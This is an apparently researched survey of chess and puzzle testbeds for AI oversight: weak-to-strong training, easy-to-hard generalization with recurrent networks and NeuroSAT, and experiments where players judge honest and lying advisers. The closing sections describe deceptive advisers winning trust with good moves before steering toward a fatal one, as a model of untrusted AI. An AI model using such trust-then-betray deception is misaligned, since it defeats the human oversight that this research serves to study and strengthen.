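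| Student | Teacher | Filtered labels | Dataset's answers | Recovery | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 6.9% | 35.4% | 36.3% | 98% | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.9% | 44.1% | 39.9% | 110% | 1.13 |
| OLMo2-7B | 28.5% | 41.2% | 52.9% | 78% | 0.52 |
| OLMo2-13B | 28.5% | 41.5% | 54.5% | 76% | 0.50 |

For Qwen3, the choice of measure makes little difference because the teacher's score was close to zero. For OLMo2, a recovery of about three quarters corresponds to a PGR of about one half. Comparing a recovery of 76% with the 40% that Burns and colleagues reported would make the newer method look almost twice as good, but much of the difference comes from the measures' different baselines.

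The two families also differ in how much they learned from correct answers. With the same number of puzzles, the 14B Qwen3 model reached 39.9% and the 13B OLMo2 model reached 54.5%. Filtered labels matched or beat correct ones mainly in the Qwen3 family, which suggests that they were "as good as ground truth" partly because Qwen3 learned less from ground truth.

### Imitating weak players and beating them

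In both of these studies, the student was a large language model that may already have known the right move. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) removed that advantage by training small transformers from scratch on only records of human games. They asked whether a model could play better than any player in its training data.

The games came from Lichess, which had about a billion for January to October 2023. Zhang and colleagues trained three models only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character of a game record. The models had no board, no list of legal moves and no information about players' ratings.

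If such a model imitates its players perfectly, it can't beat the best of them. Suppose $k$ players face the same positions equally often, and $R(f_i)$ is the average quality of player $i$'s moves. A perfect imitator $\hat f$ plays each move as often as the group does, so its average quality is the group's average:

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

The solution is to change how the model chooses a move from its predictions. A language model normally picks a move at random according to its probabilities, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random this choice is. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always plays its most probable move.

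Two players might each find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise make one particular blunder, a different one for each player. A model that imitates the pair perfectly plays the best move 40% of the time and each blunder 30% of the time, which makes it no better than either player. But the best move is now the most common choice, so at a temperature near zero the model plays it nearly every time. Low temperature works like a majority vote, in which errors that the players don't share cancel out.

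The experiment mostly agreed with this theory. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of about 1500. The third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because its data was less varied. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, stronger players agreed more on what to play. A 1000-rated player may be roughly a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, which averaging can remove, but averaging can't supply knowledge that a 1500-rated player may lack. This explanation remains a hypothesis because the measurement covers mostly openings and endgames, since almost every middlegame position occurs only once.

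The models' ratings came from 300 games against Stockfish at three reduced levels. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. The Stockfish levels got their ratings from games on Lichess against Maia, a set of programs that imitate human players. No person played against the models. The Stockfish ratings had margins of error of about 45 to 60 points, which is too small to account for the first model's improvement of several hundred points.

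Comparisons with full-strength Stockfish also suggest that the model improved mainly by avoiding occasional serious blunders. In 100 games by the first model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched the engine's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The average chance of winning after a move rose by only 2.15 percentage points, but in some positions it rose by more than 5.

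This is a second reason, besides knowledge from pretraining, why a student might outperform its supervisor. If most players make the same mistake in a position, though, the vote favors the mistake. Zhang and colleagues state that their models only removed errors and showed no sign of finding ideas that human experts couldn't. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, calls this error removal *skill denoising* and distinguishes it from *skill selection* and *skill generalization*. It uses simulated experts with different knowledge to study which kinds of variety in the data help.

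### How well language models play chess now

In 2026 tests, general language models did much better than the students in these experiments but still fell short of strong human players on hard positions. For *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested a range of models on 900 puzzles in March. Each model got the position and lists of the pieces and all legal moves. OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right first move in 76.7% of the puzzles and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in 75.4%. Most of the others scored below 40%.

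Accuracy fell steeply as the puzzles got harder, which the averages don't show. GPT-5 solved 95% of the beginner puzzles and 31% of the expert ones, while Gemini 3 Pro solved 88% and 44%. Each level had only 100 puzzles, so these figures are uncertain by up to about ten points. Newer models have come out since March, so the scores are best read as a lower limit on what language models can do.

Tang and colleagues also trained their own 4-billion-parameter model. They gave Gemini 3 Flash Stockfish's solutions, had it write explanations as if it were discovering them, and trained the small model on these explanations. After further training that rewarded correct moves, the small model scored 48.1%, compared with 40.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Because the training data included Stockfish's answers throughout, this result is not weak-to-strong generalization, although the student again beat its teacher.

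On Epoch AI's unpublished positions, the best model scored below 40% in December 2025. Five people each tried a sample of about 20 of them:

| Player's rating | Correct |
|---|---|
| 2400 | 75% |
| 2035 | 75% |
| 2265 | 50% |
| 1700 | 47% |
| 2000 (online rating) | 40% |

The sample was somewhat harder than the full set, at least for AI models, which scored an average of 5.4 points lower on it. Epoch AI released a revised version of the test in October 2026 and ran the models again, and the scores were broadly similar to the first version's.

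Specialized programs are much stronger. *Reasoning Through Chess* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2025) cites computer-chess ratings of 3645 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, and puts GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI model that was unusually good at continuing game records, at about 1700. These ratings come from different systems and are only roughly comparable, but the gap is far too large for that to change the conclusion.

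### Students and puzzles within human reach

None of the three training experiments had a superhuman student. The best student trained on weak labels in *Trust Functions* found the first move of 48.2% of its test puzzles. People solve about half the puzzles at their own rating, and they have to find every move, so the student's puzzle rating was at best about equal to that of a typical test puzzle. The models in *Transcendence* played like ordinary amateurs. The GPT-4 models of 2023 were also far from superhuman at chess.

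Patient human experts could have marked nearly all of the puzzle answers. Even the harder of the two examples that Burns and colleagues print is rated 2253, and many strong players have higher ratings. The engine's superhuman strength was hardly needed, but using an engine made it practical to label hundreds of thousands of puzzles.

These experiments are therefore evidence only about how a model learns from a supervisor worse than itself when both are below expert level. Burns and colleagues point out that a superhuman model's best knowledge might be harder to bring out with weak labels. Their students' pretraining data included human games, and so direct examples of good play, whereas a superhuman model's best knowledge may never have appeared in any text.

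Chess has student models that could be used to test this. Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer on Stockfish's evaluations, and it reached a rating of 2895 in fast games on Lichess without search, but the experiment would score it with the same kind of oracle it learned from. Leela's network would be a better choice because it learned from its own games. A researcher could retrain it on an average player's moves, then test it on hard positions like Epoch AI's to see how much of its strength it kept.

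## Training on easy items and testing on hard ones

The students in the weak-to-strong experiments learned from labels that contained mistakes. In tests of easy-to-hard generalization, all the training labels are correct, but they cover only items at or below a difficulty cutoff.

Human labels make such a test hard to interpret, because they become scarce and unreliable on the hard items used for scoring. Many label oracles handle hard items almost as readily as easy ones. A program that finds the shortest route through a small maze can use the same procedure on a maze with thousands of squares. The researcher can therefore set the cutoff between easy and hard items at any difficulty. The researcher can also train a second model on the hard items to see whether that kind of model can learn them at all.

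### Ways to grade difficulty

A puzzle rating measures how often people fail, so it is a natural choice for questions about human oversight. But it requires many human attempts, so it isn't available for items nobody has tried.

The search budget an engine needs to solve an item measures how much work the item takes for that engine. Razlighi and colleagues, who trained image and video generators to mark chess moves, recorded the lowest depth at which Stockfish 19 chose the listed answer to each of their 10,000 test puzzles. Depth 1 was enough for 7,748 of them. Those puzzles may still need lookahead, because even at depth 1 Stockfish follows captures until the position is quiet, and its evaluator learned from deeper searches.

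In positions with few pieces, a tablebase gives the exact number of moves to checkmate under perfect play. That number may have little to do with how hard the moves are to find. Mating with a king and rook against a lone king can take 16 moves, but beginners learn a routine for it.

For logical formulas, researchers usually measure difficulty by the number of variables or by how long a SAT solver takes. The number of variables is easy to control, but two formulas of the same size can take very different amounts of time to solve. For example, a large formula may contain a contradiction among a handful of its clauses, and a solver can stop as soon as it finds them. Solver time is closer to the actual work, but it depends on the solver.

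Distance from the training data measures novelty. A simple measure of distance is the number of squares on which a test position differs from the most similar training position. An unfamiliar position can still be easy, for instance if it has an obvious checkmate.

These measures often agree on average. In the chess puzzles of Razlighi and colleagues, the 462 that needed a search of depth 6 or more had a mean rating of 2232, compared with 1649 for the rest. But an individual item can be among the easiest by one measure and among the hardest by another. On seven of the puzzles, Stockfish did not choose the listed answer at any depth up to 30. Six of these were checkmates in one move where a second move also gave mate, and the engine chose that one instead. Search depth therefore ranks these six among the hardest puzzles in the set, although a mate in one is about as easy as a puzzle gets for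 a person.

### Recurrent networks that run for longer

An ordinary neural network passes its input through a fixed stack of layers, so it does the same amount of computation on every item of a given size. A recurrent network applies one block of layers repeatedly, and its user can run it for more rounds in testing than in training. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, tested whether extra rounds would let a network trained on easy items solve harder ones. They used three tasks:

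- **Prefix sums.** The input is a string of zeros and ones, and the network has to mark, for each position, whether the number of ones so far is odd. The training strings had 32 bits and the test strings 40 or 44.
- **Mazes.** The network has to mark every square on the shortest route. It trained on 9×9 mazes and faced 13×13 ones in the test.
- **Chess puzzles.** The network has to pick the first move of the solution. It trained on 600,000 Lichess puzzles rated below 1385, and the test used 100,000 puzzles above that cutoff.

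On 40-bit strings, recurrent networks did only slightly better than ordinary networks of the same depth (31% against 25% at 44 layers). With more rounds, the recurrent networks got over 90% right, while the best ordinary network in tests with up to 528 layers reached 53%. Recurrent networks trained with 20 rounds solved about half of the larger mazes, and over 70% with five extra rounds. The gains on chess were modest.

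The networks produced an answer after every round, and Schwarzschild and colleagues scored the one in which the network was most confident. Selecting by confidence requires no labels, unlike the early stopping that Burns and colleagues called cheating, so a trainer without an oracle could do it too.

Running the networks much longer made them worse, however. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, called this *overthinking* and traced it to the design of the network, which computes

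$$f(x; m) = h\big(r^m(p(x))\big)$$

Here $p$ turns the problem $x$ into an internal state, $r$ is the repeated block, $m$ is the number of rounds, and $h$ reads an answer from the final state. The network receives $x$ only at the start, and small errors in the state can build up until the state no longer represents the problem. Bansal and colleagues therefore fed $x$ into the block again in every round. They also changed the training so that the network first ran for a random number of rounds, then learned to improve the resulting partial solution over another random number of rounds. This discourages it from learning steps that work only in, say, the fifth round.

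With both changes, networks trained on 32-bit strings solved more than 97% of 512-bit strings, while the older design solved none. Networks trained on 9×9 mazes solved 97% of 59×59 mazes and 74% of 201×201 mazes. In 20 of the 100 largest mazes, the only error was a single pixel. On the chess puzzles just above the training cutoff, accuracy improved by only 4%, but it no longer collapsed after about 70 rounds.

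The contrast with chess is understandable. A longer string or a larger maze needs more of the same steps, but a chess board stays the same size, and a puzzle rated 1800 may require an idea that doesn't occur in puzzles rated 1200. Schwarzschild and colleagues doubted that Lichess ratings track how much computation a puzzle needs.

### What the maze networks had learned

A network that trains on 9×9 mazes and can solve 201×201 ones seems to have learned a general method. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) took Bansal and colleagues' trained network and changed other features of the mazes besides size. Given 3,000 rounds, the network solved every test maze up to 99×99, as long as the maze otherwise resembled the training mazes.

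In the training mazes, the starting square always had a single open neighbor. When Knutson and colleagues allowed starts with several open neighbors, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, and more rounds didn't help. Although these were the easiest mazes in the experiment by size, they differed more from the training data than the 99×99 mazes did.

The training mazes also contained no loops, and adding loops quickly ruined the network's accuracy. Its mistakes suggest that it works much like *dead-end filling*, a simple procedure that blocks off any square with only one open neighbor, apart from the start and the goal, and repeats until nothing changes. In a maze without loops, this leaves only the route. A loop has no dead end, so the procedure leaves it in place. Knutson and colleagues compared the network with this procedure on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops.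 The two gave the same output, right or wrong, 98.8% of the time. The match isn't perfect, since dead-end filling would have solved the mazes with unusual starts.

Including some mazes with loops in retraining raised overall accuracy sharply, even when the loops were rare. But the retrained networks generalized less well to larger mazes, and their errors no longer resembled those of any known procedure. The first network had solved large mazes by relying on a shortcut that happened to be valid for every maze in the original training and test sets.

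In October 2026, *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* reported another test of Bansal and colleagues' network, on 32 mazes per size. On average, each pixel of the network's answer settled after 6.2 rounds in 9×9 mazes and 19.7 rounds in 33×33 mazes. This supports the view that the network uses the extra rounds to do more work on larger mazes.

Newer recurrent designs still lose much of their accuracy on some hard test sets. *LoopSight* (2026) describes a vision model trained on easy Sudoku puzzles with handwritten digits. It completed 89.6% of new easy boards and 27.7% of hard ones. An earlier recurrent model completed 88.1% and 25.0%.

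Results can also vary widely between training runs. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) covers models that reuse their layers in a similar way. One design solved all the unseen easy prefix sums when trained at a low learning rate. At a rate ten times higher, it averaged 29.1% with a standard deviation of 46.8 points, so some runs must have done very well and others failed almost completely. If runs can differ this much on easy items, a low score on hard items from a single run is weak evidence about the method.

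### NeuroSAT

Mazes and prefix sums have fast, well-known solution methods. The SAT problem asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause of a formula, and answering it can require a long search. *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, 2018) introduced NeuroSAT, a network trained to answer this question for random formulas with 10 to 40 variables. The only training label for each formula was whether it was satisfiable.

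They had to prevent the network from guessing the answer from crude features, such as the number of clauses. So they built the formulas in pairs:

1. Add random clauses one at a time, and run the solver MiniSat after each.
2. Stop when MiniSat finds that the formula has become unsatisfiable. This is the first formula of the pair.
3. Negate one variable's occurrence in the last clause. This gives the second formula, which is satisfiable.

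The third step works because the formula still had a solution before the last clause was added. That solution must make every part of the last clause false, since adding the clause made the formula unsatisfiable. Negating one part makes the clause true, so the old solution satisfies the new formula. The two formulas are the same size and differ only in that negation, but they have opposite labels.

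NeuroSAT represents each clause, variable and negated variable as a list of numbers. In each round, it updates these lists by passing information between clauses and variables. After 26 rounds, it correctly classified 85% of new 40-variable formulas, including 96% of the unsatisfiable ones and 73% of the satisfiable ones. Selsam and colleagues could read a solution from its internal state for 70% of the satisfiable formulas.

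The 96% overstates NeuroSAT's success because the network answers "unsatisfiable" by default, with low confidence, until it finds a solution. It doesn't prove that a formula is unsatisfiable, so on larger formulas, a network that found no solutions would still get every unsatisfiable item right. The share of satisfiable formulas for which it finds a solution is the better measure.

By that measure, NeuroSAT solved under 10% of satisfiable 200-variable formulas in the 26 rounds it had trained with, and 25% after about four times as many additional rounds. It also solved 85% of 4,888 satisfiable formulas that encoded problems about small graphs, such as whether three colors are enough to color one. These formulas had over two and a half times as many clauses as the 40-variable random ones. NeuroSAT had 512 rounds to solve them, so the success rates aren't directly comparable, but the result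 shows that it can solve some larger and quite different formulas.

Selsam and colleagues also trained the same network design on 40-variable formulas, with one of three small contradictions in every unsatisfiable formula. This network classified all its test formulas correctly, apparently by recognizing those contradictions. The researchers found no evidence that it had learned a general way to prove formulas unsatisfiable. A perfect score can therefore be weaker evidence of general ability than a score of 85% on formulas of the same size.

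*Guiding High-Performance SAT Solvers with Unsat-Core Predictions* (2019) used a network to guide the solver MiniSat instead of having it solve formulas alone. The network predicted which variables were involved in a contradiction, and MiniSat used the predictions to decide which variables to try first. MiniSat then solved 10% more problems from a 2018 solver competition within the time limit. *Goal-Aware Neural SAT Solver* (2021) returned to a network that works alone. In each round, the network proposes an assignment, measures how well it satisfies the formula, and uses the result in the next round. It outperformed an earlier neural solver on every type of problem tested and needed no labels for training, because the formula provides the feedback.

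### Familiar and unfamiliar chess positions

In these experiments the researchers controlled the training data. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly which chess positions a commercial language model has seen. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* estimated familiarity from the way positions arise. It used three sets of 500:

- **Familiar positions** are openings that occur at least 1,000 times in a Lichess database of games by strong players.
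- **Intermediate positions** come from ten random moves by each side, and don't appear in the database.
- **Unfamiliar positions** have both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

The table gives the share of moves that were legal, followed by the average centipawn loss of those moves. It uses the answers that give a move by its start and target squares.

| Model | Familiar | Intermediate | Unfamiliar |
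|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37.2%, 54 | 17.6%, 394 | 4.2%, 749 |
| GPT-4o | 85.6%, 36 | 72.0%, 325 | 32.4%, 535 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 97.0%, 26 | 79.0%, 292 | 35.0%, 537 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 100%, 9 | 100%, 70 | 87.6%, 186 |

When the GPT models did little reasoning, their legal moves in unfamiliar positions were no better than random legal moves. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, both at their lowest reasoning settings, followed the same pattern. Gemini's rate of illegal moves rose from 0.2% in familiar positions to 51.6% in unfamiliar ones, and Claude's rose from 2.2% to 72.0%. Part of Claude's increase comes from a limit on answer length, which it reached in 200 of the 500 unfamiliar positions. Without those answers, its rate was 54.3%.

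The three sets differ in how often the player to move is in check, as well as in familiarity. Random placement puts the player in check in 54% of the unfamiliar positions, compared with 0.4% of the familiar ones. A player in check must deal with the check, which rules out most moves that would normally be legal and makes a careless move much more likely to be illegal. This weakens the study's argument that illegal moves are its most reliable evidence because the rules are the same everywhere and checking legality gets no harder. Depending on the model, positions in check accounted for 57% to 97% of the illegal moves in the unfamiliar set. Some of the effect remains without those positions. In the study's main analysis, GPT-4o's illegal-move rate in positions without check rose from 32.7% in the intermediate set to 51.7% in the unfamiliar one.

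Move quality is even harder to interpret, since the study had no human players for comparison. It did test Leela Chess Zero, which learned from its own games rather than human ones. Leela's average loss ranged from 3.9 to 53.7 centipawns across the three sets, so the sets weren't equally easy for an engine either. But Leela's training probably didn't include randomly placed pieces, so its results can't show how much of the difference came from difficulty and how much from novelty.

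The study also defines a *generalization gap*, the average loss in unfamiliar positions divided by the average loss in familiar ones. In the main analysis, moderate reasoning widened GPT-5's gap from about 16 to about 25, even though average loss fell by 65% in unfamiliar positions and by 77% in familiar ones. The gap widened only because loss fell by a larger percentage in familiar positions, so it doesn't show that reasoning made the model worse at handling new positions. The models were tested between September 2025 and March 2026, and newer ones may do better.

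### Testing far from known training data

Razlighi and colleagues took image and video generators already trained on other data and fine-tuned them on chess puzzles. Because they chose the puzzles, they could measure directly how novel each test puzzle was compared with the fine-tuning data. They called a test puzzle *far from training* if its position differed from the closest one in that data on 13 to 16 of the 64 squares. Their baseline copied the move from the closest training position.

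| Test puzzles | Image model | Copying the closest position |
|---|---|---|
| At most 4 squares differ | 61.9% | 52.9% |
| All | 56.0% | 18.6% |
| 13 to 16 squares differ | 50.4% | 8.7% |

Copying nearly stopped working on puzzles far from the training data, but the model scored only 11.5 points lower on the farthest puzzles than on the closest. This is good evidence that the model does more than look up similar positions.

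An oracle can also label newly invented positions. Razlighi and colleagues removed or moved one piece in each test puzzle and used Stockfish to check whether the best move had changed. The image model kept the old move 82.3% of the time when it was still clearly best. When another move was clearly best, the model kept the old one 35.3% of the time and found the new one 39.5% of the time, compared with 5.1% for random legal moves. The model therefore responds to small changes that matter, but it misses the new best move more often than not.

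Search depth is another way to measure difficulty. The next table shows how often the video model found the first move. The simple rule plays a checkmate if there is one, otherwise the best capture, otherwise a check.

| Stockfish depth needed | Puzzles | Video model | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,748 | 69.2% | 42.3% |
| 2–3 | 1,246 | 47.5% | 23.4% |
| 4–5 | 537 | 44.1% | 23.6% |
| 6–9 | 317 | 41.0% | 18.9% |
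| 10–30 | 145 | 44.8% | 24.1% |

After the first row, accuracy barely changes with search depth. By contrast, the share of puzzles in which the image model found every move fell from 89.8% for puzzles rated below 1000 to 3.8% for those rated above 2500. Scoring whole solutions makes the decline steeper, because hard puzzles are often longer. Still, a reader could conclude that the models handle difficulty well from the search depths alone, or badly from the ratings alone.

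The same study trained models to find shortest paths on small maps, where difficulty depends on at least map size and path length. The image model solved 88.8% of new maps like those in training, 79.0% of larger maps and 47.0% of maps with longer paths, so testing only on larger maps would have missed the bigger weakness.

A small drop in success rate can also hide a large loss of skill. In another task, a model had to add a queen to a partly filled board so that the board could still be completed with no two queens attacking each other. After training on boards of width 8 to 10, it succeeded on 85.2% of new boards of those sizes and on 79.2% of boards of width 11 and 12. Picking any square that wasn't under attack would have succeeded 71.2% of the time on the smaller boards and 72.6% on the larger ones. The model's advantage over that rule therefore fell by more than half, from 14.0 points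 to 6.6.

### Separating failed methods from bad labels

A lower score on hard items may mean that the method fails on them, that their labels are less accurate, or both. Engine labels may be less accurate on hard positions because a search that is sufficient for easy positions may evaluate hard ones incorrectly.

Some failures don't depend on the oracle's labels. An illegal chess move is wrong however the engine evaluates the position, and so is a maze route that passes through a wall. If such errors become more common on harder items, the method is at fault.

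A correct answer can also lose points because the answer key lists only one of several solutions. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) notes this problem in Maze-Hard, a set of 30×30 mazes that may have several shortest routes but only one training target. The study therefore adds Maze-Unique, whose mazes have exactly one route. Knutson and colleagues instead accepted any valid route of minimal length. Larger mazes with loops tend to have more shortest routes, so exact matching would penalize a good method more as the mazes grew.

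Training a second model on the hard items also helps check the labels. When Schwarzschild and colleagues did this, the networks solved over 99% of unseen strings and over 97% of unseen mazes at the harder level. Random label errors would have lowered these scores, so the failures of the networks trained on easy items must have come from the networks themselves. The check is weaker against systematic errors, because a model trained on the hard labels can learn to reproduce those errors.

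A researcher can check engine labels by repeating the search with a larger budget. Rechecking only the labels that the method disagreed with would favor the method, because it could correct errors that lowered the method's score but not those that raised it. Razlighi and colleagues searched their puzzles again with 16 million positions per search and looked for any other move about as good as the listed one. They found one in 0.2% of first positions and 0.7% of later ones, or about 130 positions. If their eight rating bands were of similar size, the hardest band had around 1,250 puzzles, and the image model failed on about 1,200 of them. Even if all 130 positions were in that band, they could explain only about a tenth of the failures.

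## Judging advice from stronger players

People can sometimes recognize a good answer that they couldn't have found themselves. Several proposals for supervising advanced AI depend on this ability, because they ask people to choose between answers or arguments from more capable systems. Researchers can test it in chess. A weak player gets suggestions from stronger players and has to decide whom to believe, knowing that some of them want the weak player to lose. Nobody consults an engine during the game, but one scores every decision afterwards, so the experimenter doesn't need an expert who is stronger than the advisers.

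### A proposal for friendly and hostile advisers

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes training two chess advisers, one to help the player win and one to make the player lose. It calls both advisers "oracles" in the older sense of an AI that only answers questions, not a source of correct labels. The player knows the odds of getting each adviser but not which one they have. A hostile adviser is likely enough that always following the advice would be worse than always ignoring it, so the player benefits only by telling good advice from bad.

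The plan uses four programs, trained by self-play as AlphaZero was: the player, the two advisers and an opponent. The advisers get more computing power than the player. People would probably first ask a powerful AI about the natural world, which doesn't adapt to their having help, so the opponent trains separately and gets no information about the advisers. Once the advisers work, humans could take the player's place.

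To show whether advice has any effect, the player would pick a move first, then either keep it or switch to one the adviser proposed. A message could contain one move, several moves, or moves with reasons. Miller and colleagues wanted to learn how much the length of the message matters and how much it helps to ask questions. In another version, both advisers speak at once and may debate each other in front of the player. The main result would be the probability of a friendly adviser below which the player stops listening. A threshold of 40% would be a worse result than one of 20%.

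Following advice can make sense even when the adviser is probably hostile. Suppose a prize lies behind one of $N$ doors and only the adviser knows which. A player who guesses finds it with probability $1/N$. A hostile adviser never points to the prize, so following the advice succeeds only when the adviser is friendly. The player should follow the advice whenever the chance that the adviser is friendly exceeds $1/N$, or just 10% with ten doors. A chess player in a hopeless position is in much the same situation, and experimenters learn little about judgment from such cases.

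A second game with doors shows when good advice earns trust. The player opens two doors, one after the other, and the doors hide a large prize and a small one. A friendly adviser points to the large prize first. A hostile adviser would never do so, so a player who finds the large prize can trust the next suggestion. In another version, one door also hides a trap that springs only if opened second and takes away more than the large prize is worth. A hostile adviser will give up the large prize to set up this trap, so good early advice no longer shows that the adviser is friendly. Chess resembles the version with the trap, since a liar can recommend many good moves before a fatal one. This is risky for the liar, because the good moves may lead to a position that the player can easily win without advice.

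### Deception Chess

In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, suggested a similar test with three human advisers, two of them lying. He wanted evidence on whether people could leave alignment research to AIs they had no reason to trust. Zane, a user of the forum LessWrong, organized the games, and *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) reports on the first.

The design called for three levels of skill. The opponent should normally beat the player, and the advisers should normally beat the opponent. The advisers could not use engines, because they had to explain their own reasoning.

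**Game 1.** Alex, the player, was at roughly 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation's scale, and the advisers were at 1500 to 1600. The opponent was Komodo 12, a Chess.com program that Zane estimated at 1200 to 1300. An outsider assigned the advisers' roles at random and told each of them their role privately. Zane was the honest adviser, and Adam Yedidia and a user called aphyer were the liars. All four discussed the moves in a chat for about two and a half of the three hours allowed.

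Both liars began with good moves to gain trust. On move 17, Yedidia suggested a pawn advance that was a serious mistake, and nobody objected much. On move 21, Zane recommended a queen move that all three advisers considered best. The liar aphyer talked Alex out of the move by inventing a worry that the queen might get trapped. Later engine analysis showed that the worry was justified and that aphyer had saved Alex from a possibly losing blunder. Komodo then gave away material, and the liars resigned in a position Alex could easily win. When asked who had been honest, Alex gave aphyer a 70% probability.

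**Game 2.** Max Thibodeaux was new to chess. His advisers were all rated about 1900 on Chess.com, and his opponent was Komodo 10, which is officially rated 1400 there. Conor Bekaert was honest, and Blake Young and Henri Lemoine lied. Thibodeaux misread chess notation at least once and played a different pawn move from the one his advisers had suggested. On move 22, Young told him to capture a rook. Bekaert insisted that this was a horrible blunder, but Thibodeaux was worried about the clock and captured at once. He lost his queen on the next move and was checkmated on move 34, with a good part of the three hours unused. Afterwards he said he had been sure Young was lying. He hadn't realized there were two liars, but once Zane told him, he named Lemoine with 90% confidence.

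Alex won while trusting the wrong adviser most, and Thibodeaux lost by following advice from someone he believed was lying. Alex had tried to judge the moves rather than the advisers. He found it much easier to tell whether a suggested move improved his position than to come up with one, but he doubted that this would hold with a larger gap in skill. Aphyer had planned to be honest for most of the game and betray Alex late, but Alex's opponent collapsed first. He thought his own play had been too poor for the game to be much evidence about superhuman AI.

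Zane found the first result mildly encouraging and the second worrying. The advisers couldn't discuss more than a move or two ahead with a beginner, so they argued from general principles. The honest adviser then struggled to make his case sound better than the others'.

Zane's series ended after these two games. If the chance of winning with such advice was the same in both, one win and one loss are consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with any chance from about 1% to 99%. Neither player had a series of games without advisers for comparison. The series is useful mainly for its detailed record of how people argued and why the players believed them.

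### Is confusion part of the test?

Zane listed the trouble with notation and the short clock as confounders in the second game. One commenter objected that both were part of the real problem. People who rely on AI for alignment research will also be short of time and unsure what is going on, and they will make basic errors in code and algebra. The advisers' job is to anticipate such errors, so the experiment should measure whether they can.

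Another reader answered that a beginner who keeps mixing up squares would lose even if every adviser were honest, and compared the setup to giving a hard programming job to a grandmother who has never written code. The first commenter agreed and thought the grandmother version might be an even better experiment, because today's researchers may understand the skills needed to align a superintelligence about as well as she understands Python. Zane replied that people in the real case will be confused about which actions work, but not about what they want.

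Having the same beginner play some games with three honest advisers, as a control, would settle much of this. If the beginner still lost through notation slips, deception wouldn't be the cause. If the slips disappeared because the honest advisers took ten minutes to explain the notation, while in the real games nobody dared to ask for that time, the confusion would be partly due to distrust. The series had no such control games, though Bekaert did explain some notation during the opening.

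One reader preferred four to six games of 20 to 30 minutes each to a single two-hour game, but Zane thought advisers couldn't make their case in games that short.

A more basic worry is that chess advisers can demonstrate their claims. With enough time, the player could have the advisers play full games against each other from the current position, then copy the winner's first move. A liar could win these games only by playing well, so the player would get good moves no matter which adviser was honest. Zane wanted to forbid this because nobody can test an alignment plan on a spare world first. But it is hard to separate discussing moves from playing them. If one adviser says a rook move loses to a knight capture, and another answers with a queen move that wins after the capture, they have already played three moves. One suggested fix was to limit each adviser to one recommendation and one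 reply to a question.

### One position at a time

Single positions avoid some of these problems. They take less time, and the player can't learn whom to trust by watching how earlier advice turned out. In *Suggestions for chess puzzles*, Zane planned to use positions with one clearly superior move, preferably one that wins by gradually improving the position, because players can often check a short tactical win themselves.

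In *AI debate*, Willis (2023) posted two such positions on LessWrong and played both advisers in each. He wrote out a complete debate for the first position. Of the five readers who gave a view on it, three chose the deceptive adviser's move, including one rated 2100. This was a hard test, however, because the two moves were fairly close in strength. One of the readers who chose correctly relied partly on a guess about the experimenter rather than on chess, since the move looked like something only an engine would suggest.

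In the second position, readers could ask questions. A player who estimated his rating at about 1450 questioned both advisers at length and bluffed about his intentions to see how they would react. He was 75% confident in the liar by the end. The liar had claimed that a pawn capture by Black would fail, and the player never asked the other adviser about that capture. When he checked with an engine later, he still couldn't see why the capture worked, even six moves on.

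This position shows how to score advice without waiting for the end of a game. Let $W$ be the win percentage that Lichess's formula assigns to an engine score. Then

$$\text{value of advice} = W(\text{move played after advice}) - W(\text{move chosen before advice})$$

Suppose the player would have moved his king to h1 if left alone, one of the two moves he had mentioned as his own ideas. Willis gave the engine's scores in pawns, and the formula converts them as follows:

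| Move | Recommended by | Engine score | Win percentage | Value of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn to h3 | Honest adviser | +2 | 67.6% | +17.6 |
| King to h1 | Nobody | 0 | 50.0% | 0 |
| Pawn to h4 | Deceptive adviser | −2 | 32.4% | −17.6 |

The player chose h4, so the advice lost him 17.6 points. If he had then won because his opponent blundered, the advice would have counted as a success in a record of wins and losses.

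The same numbers show how much trust a suggestion needs. If good advice gains $g$ points, bad advice loses $l$, and the player believes the adviser with probability $p$, following pays on average when

$$p > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

Here $g$ and $l$ are equal, so any confidence above 50% is enough to justify following the advice, and a player who was right to be 75% confident could expect to gain 8.8 points by following it. In a safe position where good advice adds 5 points and a trap costs 45, the player should be at least 90% confident before following it. Recording both the move and the player's confidence therefore lets researchers tell whether the player misjudged the adviser or made a bad decision about risk.

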